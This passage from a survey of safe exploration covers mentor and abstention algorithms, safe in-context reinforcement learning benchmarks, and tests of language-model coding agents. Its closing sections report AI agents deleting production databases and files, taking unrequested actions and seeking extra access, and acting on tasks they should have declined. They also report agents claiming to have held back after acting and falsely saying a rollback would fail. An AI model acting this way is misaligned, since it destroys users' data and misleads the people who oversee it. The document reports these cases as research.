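A helper could also test a plan for the agent. In Maillard, Mann and colleagues' *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), the learner specifies a policy and asks for a roll-out, a record of what happens when somebody runs that policy. In a large class of multichain environments, their algorithm has regret of order √T over T steps, under a definition they call active regret, and requests about log T steps of roll-outs. If T is 100 million, √T is 10,000 and log T is about 18, ignoring constants. The algorithm also did better than UCRL and another standard algorithm in simple grid worlds.

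Both totals also depend on a quantity that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues (2024) point out that this makes both totals linear in the worst case. Someone must also be able to run the policy safely. A roll-out across the lake requires an accurate simulator or a spare vehicle, whereas a mentor who knows the ice only has to say "don't cross".

| Design | What the helper does | What the agent must have | Growth of regret | Growth of requests |
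|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Performs an action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Horizon^(3/4) | Horizon^(1/4) |
| Maillard and colleagues | Runs a policy for the agent | Finitely many states | √T, but linear in the worst case | log T, but linear in the worst case |
| Cohen and Hutter | Performs an action | A prior that includes the truth | No rate | No rate, but the probability goes to zero |
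| Plaut and colleagues | Shows an action | A policy class that includes the mentor's, and a measure of distance | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

### Can the mentor do the job?

The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues are only as good as the mentor. They reply in their 2024 paper that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

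Cohen and Hutter point out that knowing a safe way to act is easier than recognising every dangerous one. A human who watches the agent and steps in may fail to see that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have done anything like it themselves. A mentor who only demonstrates doesn't have to judge the agent's plans.

The mentor must also answer before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues have in mind a surgeon who oversees an AI surgeon, or a backup driver who can take over. This works if the agent notices the problem early enough to wait for an answer, but not if, for example, its vehicle is already skidding.

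The mentor must also stay available for the whole run, because the random questions arrive at the same average rate throughout. With one step per second, 100 million steps take just over three years, and even in one dimension the agent asks at least once every 100 seconds on average. The agent becomes more self-sufficient only in the sense that one planning a longer run asks on a smaller share of its steps. In ten dimensions, it would ask about 43 million questions over the same 100 million steps. If each took ten seconds to answer, more than four people would have to work around the clock.

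The mentor must also always choose the same action in the same state, following a policy in the class the agent knows. A person who drives differently when tired breaks this assumption unless the state includes tiredness. Kosoy allows the mentor to choose at random, as do Cohen and Hutter, but in both cases the agent needs a list of hypotheses that includes the mentor's true behaviour. Plaut and colleagues describe the assumptions that the agent knows the policy class and observes its full state as limitations that future work could relax.

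### Can the agent tell what is familiar?

The case for local generalization is that all learning transfers knowledge between similar situations. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for an encoding that records only size, but a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs to know only the distance from its current state to the nearest relevant answer, not that encoding or the value of L.

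That is still a demanding requirement. A system that treats two nearly identical sheets of ice as very different, because one holds and the other breaks, must already have information about where the danger begins. With an ordinary measure of thickness, a sudden change in risk means a large L. If the risk rises from 0 to 1 over a thousandth of the scale, L is 1,000. The added risk in the one-dimensional example then rises from 0.01 to 10, and a run would need 10^20 steps to bring it back to 0.01.

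The agent could also miss a danger because a relevant fact isn't in its state. If it records the air temperature but not the thickness of the ice, a cold day in December looks like a cold day in February, and it may copy an answer that was only right in February. The paper compares its requirement to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which it calls a major open problem. It suggests that future work should allow for errors in the distances.

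### Stopping instead of asking

Many deployed agents will have no mentor available. The cautious algorithm of Liaw and Plaut is meant for them. In each round it either abstains or commits to its existing policy, and distance from the origin again measures how unfamiliar the situation is. For a run of T rounds in n dimensions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it.
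2. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), and records the average reward from committing in each cube.
3. Inside the region it commits, unless even an optimistic estimate of the reward in that cube is negative. It then abstains in that cube permanently.

The agent is therefore cautious about distance but optimistic inside the trusted region. For 100 million rounds, the radius is 18.4. Since the reward falls by at most L per unit of distance, the expected loss from a single attempt can't be much more than 18.4L. But ruling out a cube may take many attempts. If the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1 and committing loses 1 on average, it takes about 300, ignoring an unspecified constant.

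If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers learning inside the region. With one dimension and 100 million rounds, its power of T amounts to only 0.2% of the rounds, but the logarithmic factor is 339 and raises this to 73%. In ten dimensions the power alone gives 22%, and the logarithmic factor is more than 80 trillion. The bound is therefore informative only in very few dimensions and very long runs.

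The second term covers rewards the agent may miss by abstaining outside the region. Suppose the distance exceeds d with probability 1/d, as in the earlier example where one careless commitment had an infinite expected loss. The agent now abstains on the 5.4% of rounds that fall outside the region, and can miss a reward of at most 1 on each. If the probability were e^(−d) instead, only about one round in 100 million would fall outside.

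An agent that plans a longer run has a larger trusted region, with a radius of 6.9 for a thousand rounds and 18.4 for 100 million, so it accepts larger single losses. The mentor-based agent does the opposite, because its ε shrinks as the run gets longer. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model an error is irreparable only for a fixed T, since a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. A longer run doesn't make a trap or a death less serious. Liaw and Plaut suggest studying environments with inescapable traps instead.

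### When doing nothing is dangerous

Abstaining is harmless for a delivery vehicle in its depot, but not for one that is halfway over a railway crossing. A surgical robot can't simply stop in the middle of an operation either. The guarantee assumes that abstaining earns exactly 0 in every situation, so it doesn't cover these cases.

It also assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the situations it meets next. But a vehicle that waits out a snowstorm may be snowed in by the time it tries to move. Liaw and Plaut list other limits: situations may change over time, rewards may jump suddenly, and the algorithm has to know L and the noise level in advance. They also warn that badly designed abstention could make a system too conservative or too dependent on human supervision.

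Because abstaining reveals nothing, the agent never learns whether it could have acted safely outside the trusted region. Plaut and colleagues propose extending the region around cubes where committing has proved beneficial, and using the results from one cube to judge its neighbours. They also want to study agents that learn from bad but survivable experiences, as people do when they become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. A delivery agent could learn about the lake this way if it heard the ice crack near the shore, where the water is shallow enough to drive out.

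## Simulated experiments with in-context learners

Several in-context learners can learn from bad but survivable experiences, though so far only in simulation. They hit an obstacle, receive a small penalty and avoid that obstacle in later episodes, without any change to their weights. One way to train such a learner is to have it imitate an ordinary learning algorithm, and it then takes about the same risks as that algorithm.

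### Copying a learning algorithm

Developers first run a learning algorithm on many tasks and record every state, action and reward. Each record covers a whole course of learning, from the first clumsy episodes to the last skilful ones. They then train a network to predict each recorded action by minimising

−log π(recorded action | S, C)

where S is the state and C is the record up to that point. Because C is part of the input, the network learns how the algorithm's choices depend on its experience. Laskin and colleagues developed this method, called algorithm distillation, in 2023, as Moeini and colleagues recount in their paper on safe in-context learning.

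If the network copied the algorithm perfectly, every theorem about the algorithm's regret and violations would also hold for the network. A nearly perfect copy has somewhat weaker guarantees. If the network makes the same choice as the algorithm at each step except with probability ε, the two runs are identical over T steps with probability at least 1 − εT. When T is 10,000 and ε is one in a million, that is 99%. With rewards between 0 and 1, the remaining 1% adds at most 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the expected regret, so if the algorithm's regret is 100, the network's is at most 200. If ε is one in 10,000, 1 − εT is zero and this method gives no useful bound.

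By the same calculation, with an ε of one in a million, the network's chance of causing a catastrophe is within one percentage point of the algorithm's. Suppose developers distil OptCMDP, which eventually tries the lake because it has no evidence against doing so. The vehicle sinks each time in the records, but the network still learns to try the lake because it is trained only to predict the algorithm's next action.

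*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) studies this kind of training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Moeini and colleagues cite it as theoretical support for the hypothesis that the network runs a learning algorithm in its forward pass. They also cite later work on transformers that carry out temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating how much reward will follow from a state. They found no earlier work on the safety of in-context reinforcement learning.

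Any inherited bound also depends on the test tasks resembling the training tasks, because training keeps ε small only for histories like the recorded ones. Removing the dangerous early episodes from the records may prevent the learner from adapting. Moeini and colleagues tested a variant that learns from a single expert policy with random errors added, and it failed to adapt to unfamiliar grids. For their simulated robots, they deliberately kept the dangerous early exploration in the records.

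### Training with a budget

SCARED, the main method in the same paper, doesn't copy an algorithm. It trains the network by reinforcement on many tasks, with the goal of maximising the total reward over K test episodes subject to

expected cost of episode k ≤ budget, for every k from 1 to K

The network plays a series of episodes on one task, keeping its log across them, and then moves to another task. At every step it receives the remaining budget as an input. As in the primal-dual methods described earlier, a multiplier λ sets the penalty for cost, but episodes under budget do not offset those over it. Suppose the budget is 4 and three episodes cost 7, 5 and 3. The penalty is λ × (3 + 1 + 0), and λ then rises in proportion to 3, the largest excess. Using a separate multiplier for each episode would require developers to fix the number of episodes in advance, and it made training less stable.

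Moeini and colleagues prove that if this procedure reaches a point where the policy and the multiplier both stop changing, the policy meets the constraint in every episode and earns as much reward as the constraint allows. They don't prove that training reaches such a point. The constraint is also supposed to hold on tasks the agent never saw in training, and only the experiments can show whether it does.

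The simplest test is a 9-by-9 grid with a goal and 25 obstacles. The agent starts in the centre and perceives only its own position. Each step onto an obstacle adds a cost of 1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 30 steps. Goals and obstacles are mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edge in the tests. The placement formula makes a corner about ten times less likely to be chosen than a square next to the centre during training, and about ten times more likely in the tests.

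In two other tasks, a simulated point robot and a simulated car have to find a hidden goal without distance sensors. The last two tasks use simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit that they have to discover.

In all five environments, SCARED earned more reward and incurred less cost as its log grew. When the budget was larger, it took more risks and earned more reward. The highest cost in any episode of a run, averaged over the test tasks, stayed close to the budget. Safe AD, an agent distilled from a safe learning algorithm, did worse. It learned more slowly on the grid, and its costs didn't fall in the point and car tasks. With Ant, its costs rose from one episode to the next while its reward fell.

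SCARED's costs fall because it steps on obstacles and remembers where they are. If the 25 obstacles were spread evenly over the 80 squares around the start, an agent that entered ten new squares would have about a 2% chance of missing them all. No amount of training could help much, because the agent cannot detect an obstacle before touching it. The constraint allows for this by setting a budget for collisions.

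### Checking each action against the budget

SCARED receives the remaining budget as an input, but nothing stops it from choosing an action that is likely to exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a check before each action. During training, four predictors learn to estimate how much cost will follow from an action by the end of the episode. At test time, the shield takes the highest of the four estimates, Q, compares it with the remaining budget B, and multiplies the action's probability by

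e^(−max(0, Q − B))

before rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. For continuous actions, such as motor forces, the shield draws eight candidates from the policy and applies the same weights to them.

Suppose the delivery agent has 4 units of budget left and would choose the slow route with probability 40%, the fast route with 30% and the lake with 30%. If the predicted costs are 0, 3 and 10, only the lake exceeds the budget. The shield divides the lake's weight by e^6, or about 400, which lowers its probability to 0.1%. Even so, an agent that made 1,000 such choices with one vehicle would have a 65% chance of sinking it. If the predictors wrongly gave the lake a cost of 3, the shield would leave its probability at 30%.

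Kwon and colleagues also tested a hard version that excludes every action over the budget. If no action fits, it picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The results were similar in most environments. In HalfCheetah, however, the hard version incurred more cost than the soft one, so a strict rule isn't necessarily safer when it relies on inaccurate predictions.

Their formal constraint is weaker than SCARED's because it limits only the average expected cost over all K episodes. If the first episode has a cost of 30 and the next 49 have a cost of 3 each, the average is 3.54, which meets a budget of 4. The later episodes offset the first one's excess, as they would in a signed violation total.

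The theorem concerns the margin, which is the remaining budget minus the predicted cost. After one step, the best available margin is at least

margin of the chosen action − prediction errors

The prediction errors come from the cost estimates and from the model of how the state will change. These errors add up over an episode, along with the extra predicted cost each time the agent doesn't choose the lowest-cost action. Kwon and colleagues state that the analysis "does not certify closed-loop safety", so it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within budget as it acts. The shield they tested is also looser than the one they analysed, because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing it with the predicted cost.

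They measured some of these errors on test runs. The cost estimate for an action should be at least as high as the next cost plus the estimate for what follows. A discounted version of this condition held on about 90% of steps with the point robot, the car and Ant, but on only 72% on the grid and 70% with HalfCheetah.

Even so, the shield usually helped. On the grid, it raised the average reward per episode from 0.62 with SCARED alone to 0.90 and cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. With Ant, reward rose by 31% and cost fell by 74%. With HalfCheetah, the shield cut the cost by 81% but also the reward by 39%. With the point robot and the car, costs were at first higher than with SCARED alone. They became lower only from the third episode onwards for the point robot and the second for the car, and a robot wrecked by its first collision would never reach those episodes.

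Kwon and colleagues report that the average cost exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero. They do not report how many individual episodes went over budget, but their HalfCheetah results imply that some did. In those results, 25.8% of all chosen actions failed the shield's check, compared with 22.5% of actions chosen before the budget was overspent. Even if every action chosen after overspending failed, such actions must make up at least 4% of all decisions, or about 80,000 of the two million recorded.

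### Raising the penalty after overspending

Later in 2026, the same group returned to distillation in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026). They replace the ordinary learning algorithm with a teacher designed to search for the hidden task at low cost. Once the teacher finds the task, an expert policy takes over and stays within the remaining budget, as far as it knows the costs.

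On the grid, the teacher's chance of trying an untested move depends on the remaining budget, ranging from 10% with none left to 100% with the largest possible budget. But after two waits in a row the teacher has to try something, so an empty budget slows exploration without stopping it. In the speed-limit tasks, the teacher discovers the limit by speeding up until it exceeds it and incurs a cost.

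The teacher therefore exceeds the budget too. With the better of two experts, it did so in 5% of episodes on the grid and 13% with the car. With the weaker expert, it did so in 33% of episodes with the car. The main training data contain equal numbers of records from both experts, and a perfect copy would exceed the budget at the same rates.

The second part of the method, A-Lag, changes the copied policy while it is in use. An additional output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the agent multiplies the action's probability by

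e^(−λ × predicted cost)

The multiplier λ starts at zero. After each episode, it changes according to

new λ = λ + step size × (episode cost − budget) / largest budget

and it always stays between zero and a fixed maximum. On the grid, the step size and the maximum are both 1, and the largest budget is 15.

Suppose the delivery agent uses these settings with a budget of 4, and on the first day it drives across the lake and incurs a cost of 14. During that day λ is zero, so A-Lag has no effect. That evening λ rises by 10/15 to 0.67. If the vehicle is back the next morning, an action with a predicted cost of 1, in the method's units, keeps about half its previous weight. If the agent then incurs a cost of only 3 on each of the next ten days, λ falls by 1/15 a day and returns to zero, so those days cancel the penalty just as they cancelled the signed violation. λ also resets to zero at the start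 of each new deployment.

Kwon and colleagues prove that raising λ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action if the agent's history stays the same. They say this doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within budget. The prediction covers only the next step, so an action that has no immediate cost but leads to danger gets no penalty. They also chose the maximum λ to protect reward, using the largest value they tested at which the agent kept more than 75% of its reward on training tasks.

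The paper reports how often the agents went over budget, which earlier papers on this problem did not. The table compares Safe AD, trained on the new teacher's records, with A-Lag. The last column is the average excess across all episodes divided by the share of episodes that went over budget.

| Environment | Mean episode cost, Safe AD / A-Lag | Episodes over budget, Safe AD / A-Lag | Average excess when over budget, Safe AD / A-Lag |
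|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (13 by 13, 50 obstacles) | 3.85 / 3.45 | 22.9% / 18.0% | 2.6 / 2.2 |
| Point robot | 10.04 / 9.69 | 13.9% / 13.7% | 30 / 28 |
| Car | 14.77 / 11.80 | 20.7% / 16.4% | 28 / 24 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.70 / 3.59 | 12.3% / 15.8% | 20 / 13 |
| Ant | 5.55 / 4.08 | 35.6% / 18.4% | 6 / 12 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in every environment, but in HalfCheetah it exceeded the budget more often. In Ant, it exceeded the budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by twice as much each time. If one large excess does permanent damage and a small one does none, halving the number of violations may not make Ant any safer.

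A deployment on the grid lasts 50 episodes, so A-Lag goes over budget in nine of them on average. In the other environments, where deployments last 10 or 20 episodes, the average is between 1.6 and 3.3. These averages don't determine how many deployments had no violations, because the violations may be concentrated in the hardest tasks.

The evidence for a reduction in mean cost is also stronger in some environments than in others. Kwon and colleagues trained each agent three times and estimated how much the results depend on the choice of test tasks. The reduction was clear on the grid and with the car and Ant, but could be due to chance with the point robot and HalfCheetah. When they varied the share of records from the better expert, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in 16 of 25 comparisons. But with Ant and records from only the weaker expert, A-Lag's mean cost was 18.95, compared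 with 6.15 for Safe AD.

A limit on each step can block a cost before the agent incurs it. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns a cumulative budget into such limits. The simplest version divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps. The delivery agent starts with 4 units for ten parcels, so its limit is 0.4 and it has to take the slow route. After six slow trips, the limit has risen to 4/4 = 1, so the agent can take the fast route for the last four. It earns the full 7.6 and never goes over budget.

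Crossing the lake is never within the limit either, provided the agent knows that it costs 10. Tomashevskiy's safety claims depend on accurate information about the situation and at least one permitted action. In the experiments, simulated cars merged onto a highway, and the system read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator.

### A claim of anytime safety

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim for their method, SafeMeta. They say it provides "anytime safety," meaning that each adaptation step is supposed to satisfy the constraint. In meta-learning, developers train on many tasks to find a starting policy that needs only a few updates to adapt to a new task. SafeMeta starts from a policy that is meant to be safe and adapts it step by step by changing its weights, whereas an in-context learner's weights stay fixed during use.

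This is closest to how Mestres and colleagues use "anytime". Unlike McMahan and Zhu's limit, it doesn't bound actual cost. Xu and Zhu report strict compliance with the constraints in their own navigation and locomotion tests.

SafeMeta did worse in tests by Moeini and colleagues, who developed SCARED. In the speed-limit tasks, it earned a high reward but didn't reduce its violations, even though it could update its weights. Its behaviour also didn't change with the budget. In the shielding paper, Kwon and colleagues report that SafeMeta earned more reward than their shielded agent on HalfCheetah, but its average cost was around 6 when the budget was 1.

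These results are consistent with Xu and Zhu's theorem. A guarantee that each update preserves safety helps little if the starting policy is unsafe on the new task, and the test tasks for the grid and the navigation robots were chosen to differ from the training tasks. The comparison also comes from researchers who were promoting a competing method. But an operator who relied on the words "anytime safety" would not have expected the agent to use six times its budget.

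*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) proves that, if Slater's condition holds, the agent explores the test task without violating the constraint, with probability at least 1 − δ, and ends with a nearly optimal policy. As with most CMDP guarantees, a single episode could still incur a high cost. SCARED, the shield and A-Lag have no comparable guarantee for the test task.

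### Runs that continue after a violation

None of the benchmarks for these three in-context methods ends a run at the first violation. On SCARED's grid, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or time runs out. The shielded agent keeps choosing actions after using up its budget, which is why it was possible to detect that it exceeded its budget on HalfCheetah. In the A-Lag experiments, the remaining budget stops at zero, but the episode continues.

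Each new episode also starts with a reset and a full budget. With a budget of 4 per episode, an agent on the grid may step on obstacles 200 times over 50 episodes and still satisfy the constraint in every episode. This is reasonable if the obstacles represent soft furniture that a robot bumps into, but if they represented pedestrians or holes in the ice, the agent would have failed at the first contact.

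Averaging over tasks also hides rare disasters. An agent that incurs no cost on 99 test tasks and a cost of 100 on one has an average cost of 1, the same as an agent that incurs a cost of 1 on every task. SCARED's results and the main results for the shield are averages over many tasks and budgets. Kwon and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier work, including their own, so they report the share of episodes over budget.

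A stricter test would measure the probability that no violation happens. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) measures safety this way, for episodes that end at a random time. For example, if an episode has a 1% chance of ending after each step, so that it lasts 100 steps on average, and each step carries an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the probability of a safe episode is about 91%.

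Under that measure, the present benchmarks would be nearly impossible, because an agent on the grid can locate an obstacle only by stepping on it, which is already a failure. The designers also removed the distance sensors from the point robot and the car so that they must learn from collisions. This is a good way to test whether an agent uses its log, but it removes the kind of evidence that let the Mars rover avoid craters without first driving into one. To test for safety before the first mistake, a benchmark would need warning signs that the agent could learn to recognise, such as cracks in the ice.

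The runs are also short. Kwon and colleagues trained the shielded point robot and car with logs of 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes, and then ran them for 100 episodes, keeping only the latest 1,500 steps in the log. Between episodes 20 and 100, the point robot's average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.34 and its cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5. The car's reward fell from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50 and didn't recover.

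Training with longer logs helped on the grid. After 50 episodes, an agent trained with logs of 300 steps had an average reward of 0.53 and a cost of 4.7, while one trained with logs of 1,500 steps had a reward of 0.98 and a cost of 0.6. The agent trained with shorter logs had been ahead at episode 10, so a test that ended there would have been misleading. If its performance kept declining, its regret would grow linearly, even if it had learned by copying an algorithm with sublinear regret.

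## Language-model agents in tests and in use

Developers trained the agents in those simulations for one family of tasks at a time. General-purpose language models learn mostly by predicting text, but they can also improve from feedback in their context. Companies already let them work on real files, databases and accounts. Researchers have mostly tested learning from feedback with harmless choices, and have included little of it in tests with destructive actions.

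### Learning from rewards in the prompt

The usual test of learning is a bandit problem, in which the model repeatedly picks one of several options and sees its reward. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 five buttons. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the others did so with probability 0.4. In more than 60% of 20 runs with a basic prompt and 500 rounds, GPT-4 gave up the best button early and never returned to it. From then on, it earned an average of 0.2 less per round than the best button would have given, so its regret grew linearly. Across three models and dozens of prompts, the only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a ready-made summary of each button's average reward.

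Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, compared each model's total loss with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In their basic setting, the model saw the losses of all options after each round. Regret grew sublinearly in many cases, but GPT-4 failed to achieve this in some simple ones. Every loss lay within fixed limits, so no single choice could ruin a run. Arora and colleagues criticised this standard kind of regret because it ignores any damage that one choice does to later rounds.

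*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines why language models explore so little. Google's Gemma 2 models had 50 attempts at each problem. The larger models tried an average of 65% of the buttons when there were ten, and only 45% when there were 20. They settled on the best button they had found so far, even when their own reasoning favored another. That reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but the models still made the greedy choice in 64% of those cases.

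Greedy behaviour gives high regret but could be safer. Suppose one of the 20 buttons, chosen at random, destroyed the machine. A model that tries 45% of the buttons would have a 45% chance of pressing it. UCB, the standard algorithm used as the benchmark, tries every button and would be certain to press it. Schmied and colleagues trained the models further to explore more, which is an improvement only if every button is harmless.

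Language models can also learn from rewards in less artificial tasks. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) showed this for classification, though the process was unstable. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and sees all its previous attempts and scores in the next prompt. One version alternates between asking for an answer unlike any earlier attempt and asking for the best possible answer. Answers improved as the context grew in arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics, even when the model scored itself. But each attempt started afresh, and a bad one wasted only computing time. Telling a model to try something different every time would be reckless on a company's live server, where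 some mistakes cannot be undone.

More recent results are mixed. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple exploration rules beat language models on every task, whatever the limit on attempts. When asked to find the highest point of a hidden curve, the models often settled near a small peak and used most of their remaining attempts around it. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that a model's existing associations with the options' names bias which options it explores. In its first trials, two models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, so the researchers continued with larger ones. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 use more realistic settings. *VRL-Bench* gives agents a limited number of trials at computer-control tasks, and *AdaExploreBench* has them explore environments that change.

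The effect of names matters for safety because the impossibility proofs assume that an agent knows nothing about an untried action. A language model driving the delivery vehicle would have read about thin ice and might avoid the lake without trying to cross it. The same knowledge could make it careless about a destructive command with a harmless name, such as "tidy".

### Tests with destructive actions

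A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 routine jobs, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. Each job had 32 versions of its instruction, some precise and some vague, while the system and the correct action stayed the same. The agents could act without asking for permission.

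Depending on the combination, agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. In many runs they took no action, and among the runs in which they acted, the share was 55.8% to 67.8%. The main cause was an unclear target. When the instruction named the target exactly, agents acted correctly and did no more than necessary in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest.

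The possible damage had almost no effect on how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or production system, where a mistake would harm others. They asked more questions when the target was unclear, but not when the possible damage was greater.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) found that agents acted more often when an action could be undone, but that their warnings often came too late. In one condition, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned a second matching record only after making an irreversible cancellation in 63% of the runs in which it acted.

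An agent that refused every task would also avoid these errors, so *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task that an agent should carry out with a nearly identical one that it should decline. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so for 59.5% of 263 pairs. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should decline. They were no better at declining when the task would change something than when it only asked for information.

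In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. Three models tried to transfer $5 million in a task they should have declined, and failed only because the simulated account didn't contain enough money. Later versions of Claude and Gemini were better at declining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at declining.

The harness can affect how often an agent oversteps its instructions more than the model does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 500 harmless-looking tasks in which the agent could easily do more than the user wanted. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained the only copy of some production passwords, and three of the four products deleted that copy. The table shows the share of runs with at least one action outside the user's request, for three models in each product.

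| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands asks before it continues, while the other three products ran with permissive settings. The same model overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, and OpenHands still completed slightly more tasks. The OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair, but timeouts alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

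Agents also become less careful when they get stuck. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 tended to force their way past obstacles, for example by trying to get more access rights, when they could have asked the user. An earlier test, *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), found that access to files and code execution made an agent's misunderstandings more harmful.

Controlled tests have a known number of runs, so they can show how often an error happens under test conditions and which conditions make it more likely. They don't show how often it happens in ordinary work, because researchers choose tasks that provoke it. Their error counts also don't distinguish a needlessly deleted cache from a deleted database. In the test by Ji and colleagues, a script rebuilds the whole system before every run, so damage doesn't carry over. The agent doesn't keep any lessons from earlier runs either,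 so the test measures first attempts rather than learning.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted data from the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin says the rollback did work. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

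Lemkin complained that the agent had ignored its orders, so the cause does not appear to have been trial and error to find out which actions would be rewarded. Replit responded by separating development and production databases, improving its rollback system and developing a planning-only mode for the agent.

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, without asking anyone. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent's access token worked across environments, Railway required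 no confirmation, and the volume held the live data and its backups, so one call deleted both.

The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first seemed unable to recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. Railway also began applying its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours more widely.

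This case is closer to trial and error, because the agent met an obstacle, guessed at a solution and tried it on the real system. But it made only one guess, so a better strategy for exploring over many attempts would not have helped. In both cases, the owner at first had reason to think the data were permanently lost, but they were recoverable. Whether a command does permanent damage can therefore depend on backups that the agent may not know about.

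Other losses may have lasted longer. Landymore (October 2026) wrote in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Months of work were lost, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

### Incidents without a denominator

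For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. These included 158 cases of confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks, and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved a permanent loss, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

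In 28 reports, the harness had shortened a long session and dropped the user's instructions from the context. An in-context learner's log could disappear the same way.

These reports can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each one. The 40% probably overstates the share of all errors that are permanent, since people are more likely to report a lost archive than a file they restored in a minute. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly treats companies' own accounts as evidence of how systems fail, not how often.

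Near misses may leave no record. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team of three developers who had turned off approval for individual commands to save time. Two of their agents deleted tables from production systems. Both tables were temporary, and the developers intended to rebuild them, so no data were lost and the company did not count the deletions as security incidents. But none of its controls would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

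### One error in a million runs

Suppose an agent makes an irreversible error in one run out of a million, and its users start ten million runs a day. On average, it will make ten such errors a day, or 3,650 a year. A customer who starts 1,000 runs a year has only about a 0.1% chance of suffering one and may reasonably consider the agent safe. To reduce the total to one error a year, its developer would have to lower the risk to one in 3.65 billion runs.

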